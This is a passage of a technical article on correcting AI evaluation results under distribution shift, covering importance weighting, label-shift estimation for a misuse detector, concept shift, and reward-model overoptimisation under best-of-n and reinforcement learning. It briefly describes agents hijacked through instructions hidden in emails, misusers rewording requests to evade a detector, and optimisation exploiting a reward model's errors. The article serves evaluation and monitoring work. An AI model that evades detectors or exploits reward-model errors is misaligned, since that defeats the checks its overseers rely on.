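For the assistant's hard questions, σ is about 0.49, α is 0.5 and β*n* is 50, which gives a floor of 3.5 percentage points. This floor accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Grading 150 more hard questions would roughly halve the uncertainty, while grading another thousand easy ones would hardly reduce it.

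Sometimes an evaluator knows a system's overall test error but not which cases it got wrong. A simple bound still holds:

$$R_{\text{deploy}} \le \max_x w(x) \times R_{\text{test}}.$$

For the assistant, the bound is 10 × 3.9%, or 39%, nearly twice the true figure. Deployment error could reach 39% only if all 39 wrong answers in the test were to hard questions, but 19 were to easy questions, which have a weight of 0.53. The bound is more useful when the test error is very low. If a system has a test error of 0.3% and a largest weight of 10, its deployment error cannot exceed 3%, as long as covariate shift holds and the 0.3% is reliable.

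### Steps to follow

An evaluator who has graded test cases and a log of deployment inputs can proceed as follows.

1. List the kinds of case in the log and check that each one appears in the test. (How many of each to collect is a question of test design.)
2. Estimate the weights from a recent random sample of the log.
3. Find the cases with the largest weights and read them. A large weight may reflect a real gap in the test, or only a difference in formatting that the classifier has picked up.
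4. Compute the effective sample size.
5. Report the corrected error with an interval, next to the uncorrected figure. To include the uncertainty in the weights, draw new samples with replacement from both the test cases and the log, estimate the weights again each time, and see how much the result varies.

The evaluator also has to decide whether *x* records everything relevant to the error rate, which no calculation on the weights can settle.

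### When the weights break down

Suppose the vendor's test contained no hard questions. Every test question would get the same weight, the corrected error would be 2%, and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. Before rescaling, correct weights average 1 over the test cases, but here they average 0.5 because half of the deployment questions are hard. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is usually sensible, hides this warning sign. The deployment error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, since the assistant might get none or all of the hard questions wrong.

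More often the test has a few cases of the rare kind, and each gets a very large weight. The signs of this are a small effective sample size and an estimate that changes sharply when the evaluator removes a single case. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which several weighted estimates consistently understated the true error.

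The usual remedies shrink the large weights. An evaluator can cap them, or raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, as Shimodaira proposed. Both make the estimate steadier and pull it back towards the uncorrected figure:

| Weights used for the support assistant | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 21% | 190 |
| Capped at 5 | 14.7% | 372 |
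| Square root of each weight | 9.1% | 718 |

Taking square roots of the weights nearly quadruples the effective sample size but gives an estimate less than half the true value. Researchers developed these methods largely for training, where a more stable model may justify a little bias. Someone reporting an error rate should also show the result with full weights.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem with language models. They reweighted logged responses from one model configuration to estimate the quality of other configurations' responses, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used a stronger model's scores as the target. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the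 time, slightly worse than guessing.

One cause was poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the substantially different configurations would typically write. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. A configuration identical to the original should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but its raw figure was 26%. Generating new responses and scoring them with a cheap automatic judge, calibrated on a small sample of the target scores, ordered 94% of pairs correctly. If a company can run its system on real deployment inputs, collecting and grading a few new cases may be better than reweighting old ones.

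Inputs with many features (high-dimensional inputs) make huge weights more likely. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding a feature can never increase the effective sample size in the limit of unlimited data. If a shift in one feature alone would reduce 1,000 cases to an effective 667, ten independent features that each shift this much would reduce them to about 17. A classifier given the full text of every question may separate the test from the log almost perfectly, and its near-certain predictions are a sign of this problem.

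Using fewer features improves precision but can introduce bias. In *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, Wang and Rudin (2017) reduced inputs to fewer than four dimensions, often to one, which improved predictions on some datasets but not on others. Their analysis shows that dropping a feature adds little bias if its distribution has barely shifted among cases that are alike in the remaining features, or if the remaining features already predict the error well. So the company can ignore question length if it is unrelated to errors among equally difficult questions, even if customers write longer questions than those in the test.

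A newer approach trains a neural network to produce a compact summary of each input, then computes the weights from those summaries. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) tested this approach for training classifiers and found that combining the two steps beat the control versions, though each step's contribution varied by dataset.

### Predicting errors as well as weighting them

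An evaluator can also use the graded test cases to predict the system's error on each logged input, and then average the predictions. This avoids large weights but depends on the predictions being right. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{deploy}}}\sum_{j} \hat{L}(x_j) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i} \hat{w}(x_i)\left[\ell_i - \hat{L}(x_i)\right].$$

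The first term averages the predicted errors over the log. The second measures how far off the predictions are on the test cases, weighting those differences to match deployment. The result is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two mistakes.

For example, suppose the company gives hard questions a weight of 8 when the correct weight is 10, and predicts an error rate of 30% on them when the true rate is 40%. Its figures for easy questions are correct. Weighting alone gives an overall error rate of 17% and prediction alone gives 16%, but combining them gives 20%, close to the true rate of 21%.

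Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, extended this method to scores learned from proxy labels and checked it against outcomes they had hidden from the estimator. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one study, the score predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000, and they created the shift by sampling according to age. The AUC estimate from prediction alone was 0.707. The corrected estimate was 0.866, with an interval from 0.822 to 0.911, and the AUC calculated from the hidden outcomes was 0.855.

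Their other study used a natural shift, the change in Chatbot Arena's conversations over time, and the result was less clear. The corrected AUC was 0.848, with an interval from 0.814 to 0.881. Human preferences revealed later gave 0.810 and 0.812 for two versions of the score, both just below the interval and closer to the uncorrected estimate of about 0.797. Shi and colleagues point out that the later figures measure a slightly different quantity, so the mismatch does not clearly show that the correction failed. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a correction has improved an estimate just because the estimate changed.

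How the intervals are computed also matters. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, 95% intervals that treated the fitted predictions as exact contained the true value only 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for intervals from the full method.

### A variable the weights leave out

All of these methods assume that cases with the same recorded input have the same expected error in the test and in deployment. Suppose the company records only whether a question is easy or hard. The hard questions from systems administrators may be harder than those in the test. If the assistant gets 60% of the administrators' hard questions wrong, its overall error rate is 31%, but the corrected estimate is still 21%. The usual checks don't reveal the problem, because the weights are moderate and the effective sample size is still 190.

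The company can look for it by grading some new answers from deployment and comparing the results within each kind of question. A hundred hard questions would usually reveal a gap of 20 points. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar audit, with roughly 50 to 200 expert labels, before reusing an automatic judge's calibration on a new configuration. In their experiment, three configurations passed, while one designed to be unhelpful failed because the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

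### Driver assistance on different roads

Crash statistics show how much adjusting for the mix can matter. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. Between 2018 and 2021, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot and for cars using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that the Autopilot rate was 43% lower on average over eleven quarters. But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

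Tesla did not publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall had to infer them. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for both groups of Teslas, worked out the freeway and non-freeway rates that would produce Tesla's totals, and recombined them using the ordinary drivers' mix of roads, 28% freeway. The figures for the first quarter of 2021 were:

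| | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on freeways | 93% | 30% |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Adjusted crashes per 100 million miles | 38.6 | 49.5 |

The adjustment cut Autopilot's advantage in that quarter from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot. Most of the original difference came from where people used Autopilot, though a reader of the unadjusted figures could reasonably have concluded that Autopilot nearly halved the risk of a crash.

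The 10% is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. If crashes were 1.5 times as frequent off the freeway, the average advantage would be about 26%, and at 2.3 times it would disappear. The shares of freeway driving came from a study of 28 vehicles, 25 of them Teslas, with much of the driving around Boston. Goodall had to count any road with a speed limit of at least 55 miles an hour as a freeway. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, both of which carry more risk. A separate adjustment for the age of Tesla owners raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%.

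When crash rates are published for each type of road, there is no need to borrow a ratio. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Waymo, calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets in several US cities, for comparison with automated vehicles. Tesla began to separate highway from non-highway driving in a November 2025 report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that a driver must still supervise. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman called this a good start but found the criterion for a "highway" unclear.

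Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, compares crash rates within several classes of road. Teslas with the system on had a lower rate of major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features: 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local roads. Differences in the mix of these road classes cannot explain these gaps. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, any of which could affect when drivers turn the system on.

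Suppose crashes are three times as frequent in difficult conditions, and that these conditions make up 5% of the miles driven with the system and 40% of those driven manually. The system's crash rate would then be 39% lower even if it had no effect on safety. An imbalance of that size would explain almost all of the gap on local roads but much less of the gap on arterial roads. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how large the real imbalance is without data on the conditions in which people drove.

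## When base rates or meanings change (label shift and concept shift)

Reweighting a test by its inputs works only if each input has the same right answer in deployment as in the test. In an epidemic this can fail. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in August and stronger evidence during a January outbreak, so a clinic that adjusted its August results for more coughing patients would still be using August's odds for each of them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use this example to motivate label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but the cases within each class look the same as before:

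$$p_{\text{test}}(y) \neq p_{\text{deploy}}(y), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y) = p_{\text{deploy}}(x \mid y).$$

More patients have pneumonia in January, but their X-rays look like those of the patients who had it in August.

Label shift is the natural assumption when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, gives the example of two regions where a disease is more common in one but raises patients' temperature and heart rate equally in both. Covariate shift suits cases where the input determines the answer, as a customer's question determines the correct reply. If an unrecorded factor affects both the input and the answer, neither assumption holds. For instance, a hospital that starts admitting older patients may see more pneumonia and different-looking X-rays.

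### An invented misuse detector

Suppose an AI company uses a detector to flag requests for help with fraud. People decide to commit fraud before they write the request, so label shift is a reasonable first assumption. The detector flags 95% of misuse (its detection rate) and 1% of ordinary requests (its false-alarm rate). When the company tests it on equal numbers of misuse and ordinary requests, 99% of its flags are correct.

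In deployment, only 1 request in 1,000 is misuse. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are misuse and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary requests. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of requests that are misuse, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

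| | Half the requests are misuse | 1 request in 1,000 is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

Label shift doesn't change the detection and false-alarm rates, because each describes a single class. It doesn't change AUC either, since AUC compares a random case from one class with a random case from the other. Accuracy and precision mix the classes, so they change with the base rate. Here accuracy rises and precision falls. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the detector is useful, since one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

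Predicted probabilities also become misleading. A request that the detector correctly gives a 90% probability of being misuse on the balanced test has only a 0.9% probability when 1 in 1,000 requests is misuse. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found a similar problem with prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the right one with a stated probability. Under label shift, the sets included the right class less often than stated, and reweighting by class largely corrected this.

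### Base rates in real tests

Published tests of detectors for hijacked AI agents often contain far more attacks than deployment would. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that an attacker has redirected, for example through instructions hidden in an email the agent reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A released monitor built on a language model reached an AUC of 0.930 on another benchmark. When run with an openly available model, its standard flagging rule would still have a precision of only 9.6% at the same 2% attack rate.

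They also varied the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks while holding the attack rate at 2%. The first detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, because changing the mix of harmless sessions changed its false-alarm rate. Correcting only for the attack rate would not have accounted for this change.

The base rate can change which detector looks best. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compared filters for harmful text on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. The Bielik Guard filter flagged 2.83% of them with 77.7% precision, while a broader filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, flagged 19.37% with 11.4% precision. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish filter, explains that broad filters do better on its own test sets, where 43.7% or 100% of the texts are harmful, because they find more of the harmful texts and have fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. The filters also define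 harm differently. Some cover privacy or specialised advice, so a flag that counts as an error under one definition may be correct under another.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

To calculate precision in deployment, the company needs to know how common misuse is there. Under label shift it can estimate this without labelling any deployment requests. Lipton and colleagues' method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), needs only the detector's predictions:

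1. Run the detector on the labelled test and record the confusion matrix **C**. Its entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the share of test cases that belong to class *j* and receive prediction *i*.
2. Run the detector on unlabelled deployment requests and record **μ**, the share that receives each prediction.
3. Solve **Cw** = **μ**, which gives **w** = **C**⁻¹**μ**. Each weight is a class's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test.
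4. Multiply each weight by the class's frequency in the test to get its frequency in deployment.

The method works because the detector responds only to the input. If the inputs within each class look the same as before, the detector flags each class at the same rate as before, and only a change in the mix of classes can change the overall flag rate. In symbols,

$$\mu_i = \sum_j p(\hat{y}=i \mid y=j)\,p_{\text{deploy}}(y=j) = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j.$$

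Suppose the detector flags 2.88% of deployment requests. With the balanced test, the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.475 & 0.005 \\ 0.025 & 0.495 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{misuse}} \\ w_{\text{ordinary}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0288 \\ 0.9712 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the matrix is for flagged requests and the first column is for misuse. The solution is 0.04 for misuse and 1.96 for ordinary requests. Misuse was half of the test, so it makes up 0.04 × 50%, or 2%, of deployment. At that base rate, the precision formula gives 66%.

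With two classes, the whole calculation reduces to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - a}{d - a} = \frac{2.88\% - 1\%}{95\% - 1\%} = 2\%.$$

**C** must be invertible because the formula divides by *d* − *a*. If the detector flagged misuse and ordinary requests equally often, this denominator would be zero and evaluators couldn't infer the mix from the flag rate. The detector need not be accurate or unbiased, but a weak one magnifies errors in the formula's inputs. With more than two classes, evaluators can merge classes that the detector can't separate, or use its predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions. Every class that occurs in deployment must also appear in the test.

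A detector that rarely flags anything also gives a poor estimate of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in a commercial AI agent's conversations. In one setting the judge reported no defects, and no correction could recover the true rate from that result. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the formula gives an estimated true rate of 29% to 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because the paper measured the judge's detection rate on types of defect, not on individual turns.

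### How precise the estimate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. They also give its standard error. For the misuse detector it is

$$\frac{1}{d-a}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}},$$

where *f* is the flag rate, *n* the number of deployment requests, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of ordinary and misuse requests in the labelled test.

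If the company has 100,000 deployment requests and 1,000 test cases of each class, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 10 false alarms in the test. More deployment data would barely help, but testing the detector on 10,000 ordinary requests would narrow the interval to about 1.8% to 2.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample to decide how many cases of each class to collect.

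With more classes and little data, ignoring this uncertainty can make coverage too low. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) simulated a problem with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases. Prediction sets that treated the estimated weights as exact fell short of the 90% coverage target. Li, Han and Ma instead put a confidence interval around every entry of **C** and **μ**, then keep all the non-negative weights compatible with those intervals. The resulting range is valid for any sample size, and they prove that it is never wider than the range from an earlier method that inverts the matrix of intervals.

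### Maximum-likelihood estimation

BBSE discards information by counting only decisions. If the detector flags everything it scores above 50%, a request scored at 51% and one scored at 99% count the same. Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the scores themselves. It finds the weights under which the deployment scores would be most probable:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_y f_y(x_i)\,w_y,$$

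where *f*ᵧ(*x*) is the predicted probability of class *y*. The weights must be non-negative and give class frequencies that add up to 1. The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the base rate and adjusts every score to it, much as the 90% above became 0.9%. The average of the adjusted scores is the next guess, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that this method's mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. But it needs a calibrated classifier, meaning that 80% of the test requests scored at 80% really are misuse. Neural networks often aren't calibrated without further adjustment, and with raw scores the method can do worse than BBSE. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the two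 approaches as the state of the art among methods that work with any existing classifier. Maximum likelihood is the better choice for a company with calibrated scores, but a company that has only a log of flags can still use BBSE.

### When misusers reword their requests

Both methods fail if the cases within a class change. Suppose people learn which phrases trigger the detector and reword their requests, and detection falls from 95% to 60%. Misuse is still 2% of requests, so the flag rate is

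2% × 60% + 98% × 1% = 2.18%.

The company, still assuming 95%, calculates (2.18% − 1%)/94%, or about 1.3%. It concludes that misuse has fallen by more than a third, when the detector has actually got worse. It also believes that about 6 in every 10,000 requests are undetected misuse, when the real number is 80.

This mistake can't be detected from the flag rate, which would also be 2.18% if misuse had truly fallen to 1.3% and detection were unchanged. It might be detectable from the wording of the requests. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the labelled test cases by class and checking whether their features then match those of the unlabelled deployment cases. If only label shift has occurred, the two should differ by no more than sampling error. The check may still miss a change confined to 2% of the traffic.

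*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same failure when evaluators measure an automatic judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. The resulting bias in the comparison is proportional to 1/*J*, where *J* is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The misuse detector's *J* of 0.94 barely amplifies a mismatch, but a *J* of 0.3 would more than triple its effect. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, and using shared error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing any error rates.

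### Concept shift

Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a coding benchmark whose "correct" answers go out of date as programming conventions change. Many papers define concept shift as any change in *p*(*y*|*x*), but that definition also includes most label shift, since a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia when pneumonia is more common. The term is more useful if reserved for changes that new class frequencies can't explain.

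Suppose the company bans requests for help collecting personal data from social networks. These make up 1% of its traffic, and the detector flags none of them. The day after the ban, customers send the same mix of requests, so the flag rate stays at 2.88% and the BBSE estimate of misuse stays at 2%. But misuse is now 3% of requests, and the detection rate has fallen from 95% to 63%.

No analysis of the unlabelled log could reveal this, because the requests, scores and flags have the same distribution whether or not the company changed its policy. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed would also raise an alarm only 5% of the time after the ban.

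Recent work confirms the limit in several settings. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank stocks, no way of combining a fixed model's predictions of its own errors can detect pure concept shift better than chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept shift in two domains, and none of its label-free warning measures changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes cases in which the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of each stays the same, so knowing the overall class frequencies would not be enough either.

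Concept shift often comes with other changes that can show up in unlabelled data. For example, a new law may change both what counts as misuse and what people ask. A change in the questions can be a sign that something has shifted, but it doesn't reveal what the right answers now are.

Concept shift may do more damage than shifts that are easier to see, so missing it is a serious gap in monitoring. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. Truong and Koyejo call covariate shift the most common kind in AI evaluation. Both claims can be true, because the most common shift need not be the most harmful.

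### Telling the three shifts apart

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | Different users or questions | A disease or a kind of misuse becomes more common | New rules, facts or product versions |
| What stays the same | The right answer to each input | The cases within each class | In the pure case, the mix of inputs |
| Visible without labels? | Yes, if the log records the relevant features | Usually, through the mix of predictions | Not in the pure case |
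| Remedy for an old test result | Weight the cases by input | Weight the cases by class | Correct the old answers and label new cases |

An evaluator who suspects a shift can work through the following steps.

1. **Ask what changed in the world, and what causes what.** A new group of customers suggests covariate shift, an outbreak suggests label shift and a new policy suggests concept shift. If people are trying to evade the system, expect the cases within a class to change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a new relation between inputs and outcomes may come from a changed mechanism, a hidden factor or the way patients entered the data. These can look identical statistically but need different remedies.
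2. **Grade a sample of old test cases again under today's rules and facts.** This needs no deployment data. If the right answers have changed, there is concept shift, and the rest of the old test needs new answers before anyone reweights it.
3. **Compare the test with deployment, without labels.** Start with the share of each prediction. If label shift is the only possible change and **C** is invertible, the mix of predictions changes exactly when the mix of classes does. Then compare the inputs themselves, since rewording may alter the text more visibly than the flag rate. Finding no difference does not rule out concept shift.
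4. **Check whether new class frequencies explain the difference.** Estimate the class weights, apply them to the labelled test and compare the result with the log. A poor match means that the cases within at least one class have changed. A good match is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it.
5. **Label a random sample of deployment cases.** Stable detection and false-alarm rates support label shift. If similar inputs still have the same right answers, covariate shift is more likely, and if they have different ones that the new class frequencies can't explain, it is concept shift.

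*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a similar order for labelled data, testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. It also suggests comparing the inputs within each class, which requires enough labelled cases of each. Several shifts can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others.

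Some inputs may have no counterpart in the old test. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift fails for these inputs, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one. These inputs need labels whatever the kind of shift. Labels are also needed when the rules or facts may have changed, when users adapt to the detector, or when the detector separates the classes too poorly to estimate the base rate from its flags.

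The company could have caught the rewording without labelling everything, by checking 1,000 random requests that the detector had not flagged. Its own estimate implied that fewer than 1 of them would be misuse, but with detection down to 60% there would be about 8. Checking only flagged requests, as a busy review team might, would have shown precision falling from 66% to 55% but not how much misuse the detector was missing. Unlabelled data can make a small labelled sample more informative. In simulations of concept shift, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combined a stream of labelled cases with a larger number of unlabelled ones and detected the change more reliably than the same tests without its method.

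## How optimising a proxy shifts the distribution it was tested on

New customers, epidemics and policy changes alter the cases a system handles. Developers can also cause a distribution shift by training or selecting a system to score well on a proxy. In that case, the questions and their right answers stay the same, but the system's answers move towards those the proxy overrates.

Suppose the software company stops paying people to rate every answer and instead trains a reward model to predict their ratings. When tested on answers the assistant ordinarily writes, the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one 95% of the time. Once the company trains the assistant to earn high scores, the reward model has to score answers unlike those in the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the old answers do not guarantee good behaviour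 on the new ones.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift. The reward model's input is a question together with an answer. The mix of inputs changes, while the true quality of any given answer does not. But a log of customers' questions would not reveal the shift, because the questions are the same as before. And while new customers may or may not ask about things the reward model gets wrong, optimisation favours its mistakes, since an overrated answer has a high score by definition. (Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, which can arise even when the reward is always right.)

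### Picking the best of *n* answers

In best-of-*n* selection, the assistant writes *n* answers to a question and the company shows the customer the one with the highest score. Nobody retrains the assistant, so the effect on its answers is easy to calculate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of returning answer *y* when no two answers have the same score:

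$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Here *F*(*y*) is the probability that a single ordinary answer scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) is the probability that it scores lower. Their difference is π(*y*), the ordinary probability of *y*. Since *F*(*y*) and *F*⁻(*y*) are both at most 1, their *n*th powers differ by at most *n*π(*y*). No answer therefore becomes more than *n* times as likely, so the importance weights are at most *n*.

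The same limit applies to a type of error. If a share ε of ordinary answers contains the error, selection can return one only if at least one of the *n* answers has it, and the probability of that is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a reward model wrongly scores 1% of answers above all others. The highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers will then be one of these about 15% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 63% of the time.

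Selection can still help at first. Suppose 80% of the assistant's ordinary answers are correct and a reward model gives them middling scores. Another 19% are wrong and get low scores, and the remaining 1% are wrong but get the top score. Like the reward model above, this one ranks 95% of pairs of correct and wrong answers properly.

| Answers per question | Returned answer is wrong, with a low score | Returned answer is wrong, with the top score | Total wrong |
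|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Choosing among three answers removes most of the errors the reward model can detect. Adding more answers mainly increases the chance of selecting one that the model overrates. The average score keeps rising as answers are added, but with 23 or more, customers would be better off with no selection at all.

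Real reward models fail like this less often than the example might suggest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by the time it was choosing among 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as selection began, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

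Gui and colleagues used correctness labels on half of the data to decide where to cap *n*, then tested the cap on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always choosing from 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where a cap would help, so the usual test of a reward model gives some warning. But a test with 32 answers could easily miss a rarer fault. If the top 0.1% of scores all went to wrong answers, one of those answers would be chosen only about 3% of the time from 32, but 63% of the time from 1,000.

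### Why one overrated option is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that covers any choice made by maximising a proxy. Let *f*(*x*) be the true value of option *x* and *f̂*(*x*) its proxy score. If *x*\* is the truly best option and *x̂*\* the one with the highest score, then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat{x}^*) \le \inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat{f}(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\Big(\hat{f}(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

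The left-hand side is the regret. The first term on the right (inf means the smallest value over all options) is small if at least one good option has a score not far below its true value. It stays small even if the reward model badly underrates all the other good options. The second term (sup means the largest value) is the worst overrating of any option, so a single badly overrated option can make it large.

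For example, suppose a correct answer has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.8, while a persuasive wrong answer has a true value of 0.2 and a score of 0.85. Picking the higher score gives a regret of 0.7. With the correct answer as *x*, the bound is 0.75, the sum of the correct answer's underrating (0.1) and the wrong answer's overrating (0.65). This can happen even when the average error is low, and a wider search can raise the worst overrating but never lower it.

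Buckman and colleagues study how to choose a policy using only a fixed set of past data. They argue that in most real tasks bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most policies, so the policy with the highest estimated value is likely to be a bad one whose value is overestimated. They propose pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty where the algorithm's estimates are uncertain, or wherever a policy departs from the behaviour in the data. Both penalties make the algorithm underestimate more policies but overestimate fewer, which the bound suggests is usually a good trade. The second penalty is cruder, and if it is strong enough, the algorithm copies the past behaviour.

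### Overoptimisation in training

Best-of-*n* can return only answers that the original system wrote. Reinforcement learning updates the system repeatedly, with each update building on the last, so answers that were once extremely rare can become common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. They could not afford enough human labels, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of people and supplied the labels for smaller proxy models. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n*, the change in the gold score followed

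$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

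Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer systems show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical questions using rewards based on written marking criteria. On a different set of health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A developer who watched only the proxy would have trained for another 360 steps and ended with a worse model.

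### Staying close to the original behaviour

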